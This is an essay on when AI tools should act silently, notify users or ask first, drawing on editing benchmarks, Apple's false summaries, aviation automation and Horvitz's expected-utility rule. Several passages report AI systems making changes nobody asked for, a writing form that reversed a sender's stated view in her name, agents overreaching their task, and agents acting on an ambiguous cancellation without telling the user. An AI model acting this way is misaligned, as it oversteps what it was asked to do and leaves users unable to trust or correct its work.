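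Newer models probably do better, since the score rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. There seem to be no published results for them on this benchmark, but other tests give some idea. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) set 642 editing tasks in Microsoft Word, such as making one word bold or adding labels to a chart. To pass, an edit also had to leave specified parts of the document unchanged. Claude Opus 5 passed 87.1 per cent of the tasks, while three people averaged 82.8 per cent. So a good model can now make a precise, short edit about as reliably as a person, although these tasks involved one or a few changes to a specially built document, not a long series.

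Knowing when to change nothing is a separate skill. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 35 software changes that required no update to the user documentation. GPT-5.6 Sol edited the documentation anyway in 18 cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in five. Better instructions can help. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) measured unnecessary changes to computer code and found that a more explicit prompt roughly halved them for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview without making its fixes less successful, but made almost no difference for one version of Qwen3.

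### Three cases outside the laboratory

Apple's phones can use a language model to condense several notifications into one line. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) reported that this feature had turned a BBC headline about the man charged with killing an American insurance executive into "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", and a New York Times headline into "Netanyahu arrested". Neither event had happened. According to TapSmart, a small arrow icon showed that Apple's software had written the summary. The icon was a kind of case notice, but readers had to know what it meant, and the notification still appeared to come from the BBC.

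The BBC complained that some of Apple's summaries completely contradicted its reporting. Apple first promised to make it clearer when a text was a summary (Silicon UK, *Apple To Update AI After False Headlines Reported*), then suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025 (Silicon UK, *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors*). Silicon Republic listed the changes planned for their return: italic text, a warning that the feature was prone to error, and a way to switch it off for each app. Suspension was the better response because italics can show that a machine wrote the line, but the reader would still have to open the article to find out whether it was true.

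In 2025, YouTube altered some creators' Shorts, its brief vertical videos, to make them look clearer, without telling the creators. Some noticed that their faces looked strange, and YouTube then confirmed that it was running an experiment. Viewers were even less likely to notice, because they had never seen the originals and could reasonably assume that the creators had chosen the effect.

The third case is cruder. In *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, the archival producer Rachel Antell (2026) describes trying an online form that offered to help Californians write to their attorney general, who was suing to block a merger between Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery. She typed 14 words thanking him for trying to stop the merger. The form produced an email in her name that urged him to drop his opposition and included a memory of struggling to find work,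 which she had never described.

Antell opposes the merger and suspects that the form's conclusion was fixed in advance. If so, the form presented a campaign letter as help with writing, rather than making an editing error. The software company's founder says that it helps people tell their real stories. Antell caught the change because senders could review the draft before it went out. A sender with no strong view on the merger might have let it through, and the attorney general would then have received a signed personal story with no sign of what the sender had typed.

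### What tracked changes catch

Word processors have long handled unwanted edits with tracked changes, which strike through the old words, colour the new ones, and let the writer accept or reject each change. The software produces these marks by comparing the two versions. This is safer than relying on the model's summary of its edits, which needs checking just as an agent's account of its work does.

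Marking changes in colour works well for a few small edits. If a model has rewritten every sentence, almost the whole page is coloured and the marks no longer show the writer where to look. A side-by-side view is easier to read, but the writer has to go through both versions. It therefore helps to limit how much the model may change at once. *PatchWrite* (2026) describes a tool for scientific manuscripts that lets a model propose one small edit, checks that the document still compiles, and restores the old version if it doesn't. This check catches errors such as a missing bracket, but not changes in meaning such as a missing "perhaps".

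The bigger difficulty is that people don't look very closely. In *TreeWriter*'s (2026) user study, participants liked highlighted changes and found versions easier to compare, but many still accepted suggestions without close inspection, even though the tool prompted them to confirm each one. *PeerPen* (2026) found a different problem with a writing aid for mental health peer supporters. The tool showed old text in red and new text in green, but participants could not always tell which part of a long reply a suggestion applied to, or why the new wording was better.

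Telling people to check the text doesn't solve this either. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers asked people to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Edits were so much rarer and smaller than expected that the researchers changed their planned analysis and recorded only whether a person had edited at all. Some participants may have agreed with every word. But *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people readily accepted suggestions they only loosely agreed with, and one participant explained that the suggestions "didn't contradict" what they were going to say. That is a much lower standard than saying what the writer meant. A writer who applied it would catch the problem in Antell's letter, but few of the small shifts in the political posts.

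Expertise seems to help people judge AI-written text. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that authors changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-written abstracts than in human-written ones, but those with doctorates edited the AI-written ones more. The less experienced authors apparently mistook fluent writing for good writing.

Another weakness of accepting edits one by one is that an accepted repair can make part of the work worse. *Beyond Instruction-Driven Editing* (Lyu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that points out possible problems in a scientific poster, repairs only those the user accepts, and shows a preview before making the change permanent. The repairs resolved 87.6 per cent of the accepted problems. An AI model then scored the affected parts before and after, without being told which version came first. The average score rose by 22.7 points, but 14.8 per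 cent of the parts the model could assess scored lower after the repair.

These results are compatible because they measure different things. Enlarging a caption, for example, could make it readable but crowd the figure next to it, and a tool that checks only whether it made the requested change would report success. The experiment used a fixed rule for accepting problems and had no users, so it doesn't show how many of the bad repairs a person would have rejected in the preview. It does suggest that the preview should show the whole poster, not only the repaired caption.

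An editor, like a keyboard, could keep its strongest marks for the riskiest changes, such as those to numbers, negatives and words like "perhaps" or "if". InkSync, an earlier system described in *Beyond the Chat* (2023), did some of this. It warned users when an edit risked introducing false information and helped them verify it, and two usability studies supported the approach. An editor using a list of risky words would have flagged the lost "perhaps" in the student's essay, but it might have missed the swap of "perks" for "drawbacks", because spotting that takes some understanding of the argument.

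### Where EU law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act also distinguishes light editing from changes of meaning. Article 50(2) requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output so that software can detect that it was artificially generated or manipulated. The duty doesn't apply to the extent that a system performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or doesn't substantially alter the input or its meaning.

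Correcting "wprd" to "word" is clearly exempt. The student's essay is harder to classify, because the tool was told to fix the grammar but reversed a premise. Since the two exceptions are joined by "or", a company could argue that a grammar tool is exempt whatever its mistakes. The more natural reading is probably that reversing a sentence's meaning isn't standard editing. But a provider can't easily sort its outputs into exempt and non-exempt, since it would need to detect the errors its model failed to avoid.

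The rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. AI World's *Anthropic starts watermarking Claude's output* (2026) reports that systems already on the market have until the end of the year. A voluntary code of practice, which about 190 organisations had signed by July, gives companies a way to show how they comply.

A separate rule, Article 50(4), governs disclosure to readers. Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that, for text, it covers only material that informs the public on matters of public interest, so most edited social media posts fall outside it. It also exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility. Because people review fluent text lightly, that exemption may cover much text that nobody has really checked.

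Neither rule requires a tool to show the writer what it changed. Both help other people find out that AI was involved, but that would have been of little use to the student whose premise was reversed.

### Claude's invisible watermark

Anthropic's response to Article 50(2) is an example of general notice without case notice. In August 2026, the company wrote on an updated help page that new Claude models would watermark their text. But the law firm Barnes & Thornburg noted that individual answers had no visible label and that users couldn't turn the watermark off.

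Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), published a few days later, explains the method. After "The weather today was cold and", a model might continue equally well with "grey" or "overcast", and normally a random number determines the choice. With watermarking, a secret key and the preceding words determine it instead. Each choice still looks random, but over a long passage someone with the key can calculate how likely it is that Claude produced the text. The watermark can't be applied where only one word is right, because there is no choice for the key to determine.

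Anthropic said it added the watermark to comply with the law, and applied it worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit it by region. It also reported that its tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability. Pearl (2026), in *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt*, quotes one user who asked why somebody outside the EU should have to accept a watermark on work from a paid subscription. Others admitted that they didn't want clients or teachers to detect their use of AI. Several posted that they had cancelled, though Anthropic said cancellations had not risen.

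The stronger objection to a watermark comes from people who write their own text and use Claude to polish it, not from students who want to deceive a teacher. Anthropic acknowledges that a watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. The mark depends on how many words Claude chose, which is a poor guide to how much the meaning changed. A faithful translation carries a full watermark because Claude chose every word, while a proofread essay may carry too little to detect even if Claude reversed the meaning of a clause.

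A general notice is easier to defend for Claude's watermark than for Excel's conversions, which affected only some entries. The watermark applies to nearly everything the covered models write, and it isn't meant to change what the text says, so a message under every answer would add very little.

A user can't find out whether her own text would test positive for the watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* states that detection is in private preview for eligible organisations, including regulators, media, fact-checkers and educational organisations, and for some businesses that have to check their own output. A university could therefore get access to the detector, but a student who had asked Claude to tidy her essay could not. Letting users test their own text would fix this, but it would also help people who want to edit text until the watermark disappears.

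## Does telling people what a system did help them catch its mistakes?

Underlines, tracked changes and similar marks are worth having only if they help people catch mistakes. To catch one, a person must notice that the tool did something, judge that it was wrong, and still be able to fix it. The typist writing to Mr Shur does all three if she sees the underline beneath "Sure", remembers how he spells his name, and corrects the word before sending the message. Studies often measure only one of these steps or combine them into a single score. So a notice that everyone sees can look successful even if no one can tell from it whether the tool was right.

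### Autopilots that hide a growing problem

In 1985, an outer engine on a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The uneven thrust would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. By then the crew had no time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) uses this case to argue that the fault lay in poor feedback, not in automation itself. The autopilot made larger and larger corrections without reporting them. If the captain had handed the controls to a first officer instead, the first officer would probably have mentioned that he kept having to correct more, and the captain would have looked for the reason.

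Another of Norman's cases involves no automation. In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated at the controls. He usually didn't answer his first officer's callouts, so his silence raised no alarm. United Airlines had earlier run simulator tests in which captains pretended to be incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground, and the other pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

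Good feedback is hard to design, partly because people can miss a signal that is in plain view. In a third case, an autopilot was compensating for a fuel leak by turning the control wheel in front of three people, and none of them noticed the wheel until the second officer had pointed out an odd fuel gauge reading. Norman later took part in an informal simulator replay of the incident, and the second officer in the replay also missed the wheel, although he had read the accident report. Norman warned against just adding alarms, and said nobody yet knew how to design feedback that kept people informed without annoying them.

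In a later essay, Norman summarised the article as a warning that automation is most dangerous when it mostly works, because the people supervising it become complacent. This diagnosis is somewhat different, since better feedback helps people who are looking for problems but may do little once they stop expecting them.

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws on simulator studies, surveys and incident reports from airline pilots. An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its crew didn't expect, or doesn't do something they expected. Pilots described asking "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" They mostly discovered the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, for example when the plane flew through the altitude where it should have levelled off. Biologists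 similarly discovered Excel's date conversions from the damaged data.

Woods and Sarter found that surprises were most likely when the system acted without an immediate instruction, its users misunderstood how it worked, and it gave weak feedback about what it was doing. They also observed that a clumsy interface takes the most attention to use when something is already going wrong. A message that is easy to read on a quiet flight may therefore appear when the crew is too busy to read it.

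### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX met all three conditions. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. It did so by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, and most MAX pilots didn't know it existed.

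According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing approved an expanded version of MCAS in March 2016. A few hours later, its chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the crew manual, describing it as "completely transparent to the flight crew". He meant that pilots wouldn't notice it, which is nearly the opposite of what "transparent" means in research on automation. The staff found no evidence showing whether he knew MCAS had been expanded.

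According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked automatically, that pilots weren't expected to encounter it in normal operation, and that existing procedures would deal with a fault. This resembles Weiser's point that a driver needn't know about the motors in her car. But this reasoning didn't account for what would happen if the sensor was wrong. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic.

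On 28 October 2018, a mechanic fitted a Lion Air MAX with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The table compares that aircraft's next two flights with the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed the following March.

| Flight | Did the crew notice? | Did they find the right response? | Could they carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 43 | Yes, they saw the stabiliser moving | Yes, after 12 activations and about 3 minutes 40 seconds | Yes, they switched off its electric control and flew on |
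| Lion Air 610 | They felt the controls grow heavy, but may not have noticed the stabiliser | No | The captain held altitude for a time, but the first officer could not |
| Ethiopian 302 | Yes | At least partly, since they switched off the electric control | No, they could not turn the wheel by hand |

The crew of flight 43 solved the problem without having heard of MCAS, so knowing about it was not strictly necessary. KNKT concluded that this knowledge would have improved the pilots' chances, because without it they needed longer to understand the problem. The crew was also lucky that a third pilot was travelling in the cockpit and warned that the aircraft was diving. After the flight, the captain recorded the warning messages in the maintenance log, but not the switches that had solved the problem. The crew of flight 610 flew the same aircraft the next morning without that information,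 and all 189 people on board died.

On flight 610, the control column shook continuously to warn of a stall, while other alerts reported disagreements in airspeed and altitude. KNKT found that these alerts hid the actual fault, and that the shaking may have drowned out the sound of the wheel that turns with the stabiliser. The MAX was also supposed to display an alert when its two sensors disagreed, but a software error had disabled it on aircraft without an optional indicator, including this one. If that alert had appeared on flight 43, the mechanics would probably have found the bad sensor.

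The Ethiopian crash suggests that disclosure alone may not be enough. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, pointed out that Boeing had given all MAX operators information about MCAS four months before the crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that regulators required written instructions for pilots but no formal training.

According to the cockpit recording summarised in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the crew switched off the electric control and then struggled unsuccessfully to turn the manual wheel. In their report, quoted by AirInsight, the investigators called the forces on the controls "physically unmanageable by both flight crew members". The NTSB maintained that the crew could have recovered with correct handling. Even if the NTSB was right, a written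 notice was a poor substitute for practice, and software that compared both sensors would have been better than either.

### Experiments on showing an aid's reasoning

Crashes show how feedback fails. To measure how much feedback helps people, researchers run experiments that vary how much the same aid reveals about itself. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked people to direct a mixed group of simulated unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software aid recommended one plan and offered another as a backup.

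Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions. In one block the aid gave basic information about its plans, in another it added its reasoning, and in the third it also showed projected outcomes and its uncertainty. The recommended plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants chose better plans and trusted the aid more when it gave them more information. Their workload and response times didn't increase, although earlier experiments had found increases in both.

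The experiment was well suited to this kind of disclosure. Participants who always accepted the recommendation would have been right only 62.5 per cent of the time, so it was worth checking. The errors came from facts the aid had not properly taken into account, and showing its reasoning can reveal such gaps. Nadia, the loan officer in the seamful design example, needed the same help. Every mission also stopped for a decision, so participants could not miss the plan. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about how people judge a recommendation, but almost none about whether they notice a silent action.

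*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024), a systematic review of 17 controlled experiments, supports the result, with a similar limit. Showing more of the automation's workings tended to improve performance and people's grasp of the situation without adding to their workload. The evidence was most promising for people who responded to the system's proposals or supervised it, and less clear for people who only monitored it. Most people whose software corrects things in the background are closer to the monitoring group.

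More information can also make matters worse. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues tested an aid that suggested route changes for a convoy. People were less complacent about accepting its suggestions when it showed the reasons for them. When the researchers also added ambiguous information, complacency returned and performance fell. Perhaps participants found it easier to defer to the aid than to interpret the extra information.

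### Warnings that people stop seeing

People in an experiment see a message for an hour or so and know that somebody is studying their decisions, while everyday users see it for years. If the message appears often and seldom matters, users pay less attention to it over time, an effect psychologists call habituation.

Some of the largest datasets come from browser warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed during ordinary browsing. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. When the warning said that the browser couldn't verify a site's identity, users continued 33 per cent of the time in Firefox and 70 per cent in Chrome.

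The warnings worked better than their reputation suggests, since most people turned back from malware. Identity warnings were often false positives caused by a site's badly configured certificate, so continuing was often the right decision. The difference between the browsers may be partly due to repetition, because Firefox could save a user's decision to accept a particular site, while Chrome kept showing the warning.

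To observe habituation more directly, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) repeatedly showed security warnings to people in a brain scanner. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* reports that activity in the brain's visual processing areas fell a lot by the second viewing and kept falling after that. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. However, a weaker response to a familiar picture is normal and may only mean that the brain recognises it faster, so the scans alone can't show that anyone ignored a warning they should have heeded.

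The same group followed this up in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018). Over five days of scans and eye tracking, people's attention to warnings declined but partly recovered overnight. In a separate three-week experiment, people installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings varied in appearance. Varying the appearance would suit a keyboard badly, since some people in the WiseType pilot forgot what even a few fixed colours meant.

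People can also obey a warning without understanding it. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues redesigned Chrome's identity warning to make the safe choice prominent and the unsafe one harder to reach (*Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015). Nearly 30 per cent more users chose safety, but the researchers said they had failed to make the warning easy to understand. Steering users this way works when the designers know which choice is right. It can't help the typist decide whether a model's rewrite of her paragraph is fair, because the software can't determine that either.

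### What doctors' overrides mean

Hospital software warns doctors about drug allergies, interactions and doses. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the research and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of alerts. An override shows only that the doctor went ahead with the order. She may have read the alert carefully and known that it didn't apply, so such figures don't prove that doctors no longer read alerts, though people often cite them as proof.

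*Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined system records of 157,483 alerts, of which doctors overrode 52.6 per cent. The researchers judged a sample of the overrides against clinical criteria and classified 53 per cent as appropriate. If the sample was representative, doctors wrongly dismissed about a quarter of all alerts.

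The figures for particular kinds of alert differ much more.

| Alert | Overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |

The allergy alerts mostly needed better targeting, since they interrupted doctors who had good reasons to proceed. The kidney alerts were usually right, but doctors dismissed them anyway. A hospital that looked only at override rates would judge the two kinds of alert equally unsuccessful. Showing fewer allergy alerts might also help doctors heed the kidney alerts, by giving them less reason to expect a false alarm.

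Research on repeated alerts supports this. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians. For each extra reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept one. Acceptance also fell as more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But the researchers found no sign that clinicians tired of a newly introduced alert simply with time. The study was observational, so patients with many reminders may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that developers can reduce alert fatigue by not repeating a message the user has already considered and dismissed.

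### Explanations from language models

A language model can explain any answer, including a wrong one. The explanation is also generated text, and it may be persuasive without accurately describing how the model reached the answer. People are more likely to accept a tool's wrong output, which is called overreliance, when that output seems convincing.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources to check or when its explanation contradicted itself.

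Explanations can improve overall results while making people worse at catching mistakes. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, a user accepts 64 of the right answers and rejects 8 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 72 good decisions. With explanations, she accepts 72 of the right answers but rejects only 6 of the wrong ones, which makes 78. A design that lets more errors through could therefore look better in a study that reports only total accuracy. This happens more easily with better models, because right answers make up more of the total.

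A bad explanation can also make people doubt a correct answer. In *Explanations Considered Harmful* (2024), Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues gave people logic puzzles with advice that was correct in 13 cases and wrong in six. In six of the 13 correct cases, the explanation supported the advice but had nothing to do with the puzzle. The researchers warn that people may judge the explanation instead of the advice itself, and so reject correct advice when the explanation is poor or accept wrong advice when the explanation is good.

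Showing the model's confidence seems more promising, provided the confidence is accurate. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people who read models' default explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But showing confidence can't help users catch the errors a model is confident about, which are the ones they are least likely to check.

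*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three ways of making people more careful. In an online experiment, 400 participants answered law-school logic questions or estimated quantities in pictures, then saw a model's advice and could change their answer. Some saw a disclaimer, some saw highlighting on uncertain parts of the text, and some received advice that left them to work out the final answer. These measures reduced overreliance, but generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the model. People who are warned about a tool may trust it less overall, and so reject some of its correct answers too.

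People also have trouble judging how well they have done with a model's help. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems to solve with ChatGPT. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. The experiment used a model that is now old. A newer one would get more of the problems right, which would reduce the overestimate without making people any better at spotting the remaining errors.

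### Making people stop and think

If people accept explanations too readily, a tool could make them think before it shows its answer. Cabitza, Natali and their colleagues call this frictional AI, meaning decision support that deliberately adds effort where an easy answer might discourage thought. A doctor might have to record her own diagnosis first, or compare similar cases instead of receiving a verdict. The researchers argue that effortless support narrows people's attention and, over the years, erodes the skill they need to check the tool's answers.

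There is some evidence that doctors who use AI become worse at finding problems without it. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths that can become cancerous. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found such growths 28.4 per cent of the time before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused the drop. If AI use did cause it, a notice on each AI finding would not prevent it, because doctors would see every notice and still become worse at judging the findings.

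In *To Trust or to Think*, the best-known test of adding friction to AI advice, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some saw the AI's advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These obstacles reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and explanation immediately, but didn't eliminate it. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, although they presumably needed the least help.

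Results from medicine are weaker. For *Never Tell Me the Odds* (2024), Cabitza, Natali and colleagues asked 16 orthopaedic doctors to look for spinal fractures in X-rays. After recording a first diagnosis, each doctor saw similar past cases, some with a fracture and some without, but no recommendation. The doctors, especially the less experienced ones, found the cases useful and became more confident, but their accuracy didn't improve notably. The researchers treat the extra confidence as a benefit, but critics fault ordinary explanations for raising confidence without improving accuracy. With only 16 doctors, the study could also have missed a real improvement.

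Friction helps only if the person has something to compare with the tool's answer. A doctor who has already written down "no fracture" will notice when the software disagrees. A ten-second delay before accepting a rewritten paragraph gives the typist nothing to compare it with, and she may spend the delay looking at another window. Asking her beforehand what the paragraph must keep, for example that her visit on the 14th isn't certain, would be more useful, because she could then check the rewrite for that point. But she would tire of this if the tool asked about every paragraph, and approval prompts for agents have the same problem.

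Developers also have a reason to avoid effective friction. In the ingredient experiment, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that chose between versions by asking users which they preferred would probably have dropped those designs first.

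## How can one calculate whether to act silently, tell the user or ask first?

Every notice or question takes some of the user's attention, so a tool needs a way to decide which are worth sending. One way is to estimate how likely each option's possible outcomes are and how good or bad each would be, then choose the option with the best average result. Decision theorists call this average the option's expected utility, where utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome.

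### Horvitz's rule for acting and asking

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz applied this idea to interfaces in which either the user or the software can take the next step. His example was LookOut, a program that read the email a person had just opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It could then open her calendar and draft an appointment.

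G means that she wants the calendar, A means that the software opens it, and ¬ means "not". p is the probability of G given the evidence E, which here is the text of the email. The rule uses a utility u, between 0 and 1, for each of four outcomes. The figures here are invented.

| | She wants the calendar | She doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut opens it | u(A,G) = 1 | u(A,¬G) = 0.5 |
| LookOut does nothing | u(¬A,G) = 0.4 | u(¬A,¬G) = 0.9 |

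The expected utility of acting is p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G). For doing nothing, it is p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G). Let b be the benefit of a wanted action, u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), and let h be the harm of an unwanted one, u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G). Subtracting the second expected utility from the first leaves p × b − (1 − p) × h. Acting is better when this is positive, which happens when p is above the threshold

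p* = h / (h + b).

In the example, b is 0.6 and h is 0.4, so p* is 0.4. LookOut should open the calendar even if there is a 55 per cent chance she doesn't want it, because closing an unwanted calendar is less trouble than finding the right day by hand. The threshold depends on the situation. If she is concentrating on something else, u(A,¬G) might drop to 0.3, which would raise the threshold to 0.5.

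Horvitz then added the option of asking, which he called dialog (D). A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action but less convenient than a wanted one. Suppose u(D,G) is 0.85 and u(D,¬G) is 0.8. Comparing the options two at a time gives two thresholds. LookOut should do nothing when p is below 18 per cent, ask when it is between 18 and 67 per cent, and act without asking when it is above 67 per cent.

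LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Even a threshold chosen by feel implies a judgement about harm and benefit. For example, a designer who lets software act only when there is at least a 90 per cent chance that the user wants the action treats an unwanted action as nine times as bad as a wanted one is good. Many designers still work by feel. *Facilitating Proactive and Reactive Guidance for Decision Making on the Web* (Huang and Narechania, 2026) describes a browser assistant whose designers chose its triggers for offering help heuristically and refined them as they built it.

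### What a notice is worth

When LookOut was wrong, the user could see the mistake because an unwanted calendar appeared on her screen. She may not notice a changed word or file, so a tool that makes such changes also has to decide whether to tell her. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which proposes a theory of how AI systems should take the initiative, describes a precedent called attention-sensitive alerting. The software weighs a message's importance and the harm from delaying it against the disruption of interrupting the user.

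The same reasoning can also apply to notices about a tool's own actions. The formula here is only an illustration; it isn't in Horvitz's paper, and nobody has tested it on users. It uses six quantities, with times in seconds.

| Symbol | Meaning | Spelling change | File change |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the action is wrong | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| d0 | Chance that the user catches an error without a notice | 0.6 | 0.2 |
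| d1 | Chance that she catches it with a notice | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| L | Loss if she doesn't catch it | 15 | 10,860 |
| f | Cost of fixing it if she does | 5 | 60 |
| c | Cost of the notice | 0.5 | 5 |

Without a notice, the expected loss is q × [(1 − d0) × L + d0 × f]. A notice replaces d0 with d1 and adds c. Subtracting one from the other shows that the notice is worth sending when

q × (d1 − d0) × (L − f) > c.

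For the spelling change, the left side is 0.02 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.06 seconds, well below the half second that the notice takes. For the file change, which the user can still undo, it is 0.02 × 0.5 × 10,800 = 108 seconds, far more than the five seconds that the notice takes. The second result doesn't depend on precise estimates, since the notice would still be worth sending if the possible saving were 20 times smaller.

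The left side is also the most time that a notice should take from the user. A bubble that takes half a second to read is too slow for a routine spelling change, but a faint underline might take less than 0.06 seconds of attention on average. The answer also differs between users. When Ms Thier types her surname and the keyboard changes it to "Their", q is close to 1, so a notice is worth about three seconds of her attention.

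### Actions that nobody can undo

A notice saves L − f only if the user can still fix the error. If an agent permanently deletes the only copy of a file, catching the mistake doesn't reduce the loss, so f equals L and the notice saves nothing, however large the loss is. It might still help the user prevent another deletion.

Asking first can still prevent the loss. Let r be the chance that the user refuses a wrong action when asked, and k the time lost to the question, including any wait for her answer. If she approves every correct action, the expected loss from asking is q × (1 − r) × L + k. The table uses the file figures, with r at 0.7 and k at 15 seconds.

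| Expected cost in seconds | Act silently | Act and notify | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can undo the change | 174 | 71 | 80 |
| Nobody can undo it | 217 | 222 | 80 |

If she can undo the change, telling her is slightly better than asking first because she catches as many errors and spends less time. If nobody can undo it, asking first is much better than acting silently or telling her afterwards.

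The value of 0.7 for r may be optimistic. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested how people responded when agents tried to go beyond their task. Among participants who had written their own permission rules, those rules triggered prompts for 199 such actions, and the participants refused only 66, a third. With r at a third, asking about the deletion would lose her about 160 seconds, which is still better than acting silently but much less reassuring than the result with r at 0.7. If the software can save a copy first, that is often better than asking, because she can then undo the deletion and a notice is enough.

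Developers therefore need to know which actions are reversible, which isn't always obvious. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agent actions into five classes of recoverability and by default asks the user about the top three. It warns that an action can harm people before anyone compensates for it. For example, an agent that pays the wrong person might get the money back a week later, after the rent was due. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo in terms of consequences, not only commands. Restoring yesterday's price list is easy, but it doesn't cancel orders customers placed at the wrong prices.

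*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that email third parties, move money or change live databases. It argues that reviewing irreversible actions afterwards isn't enough if they would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It also suggests that the agent hold back only the steps that depend on the user's answer and continue with the rest, which would reduce k.

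Users seem to want to be asked first in roughly the same cases. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students' demand for confirmation appeared to depend on whether an action was irreversible and visible to others, not on how much was at stake. But the tasks differed in several ways at once, so the study can't separate these causes.

An undo button also does little for a user who doesn't know she needs it. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on requests such as cancelling a flight for Sophia Silva, where the search displayed one matching reservation but reported that there were two. They argue that an agent may act only if it has checked the assumption behind the request, asked the user about it, or told her about the doubt while she can still undo the action. When the researchers made the actions reversible for 13 agents, those that had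 held back acted more often. Yet 11 of the 12 agents that acted despite the second match told the user about it in at most half of those runs. In the formula, the undo button reduced f, but without a notice the chance of catching the error stayed at d0.

### The cost of needless notices

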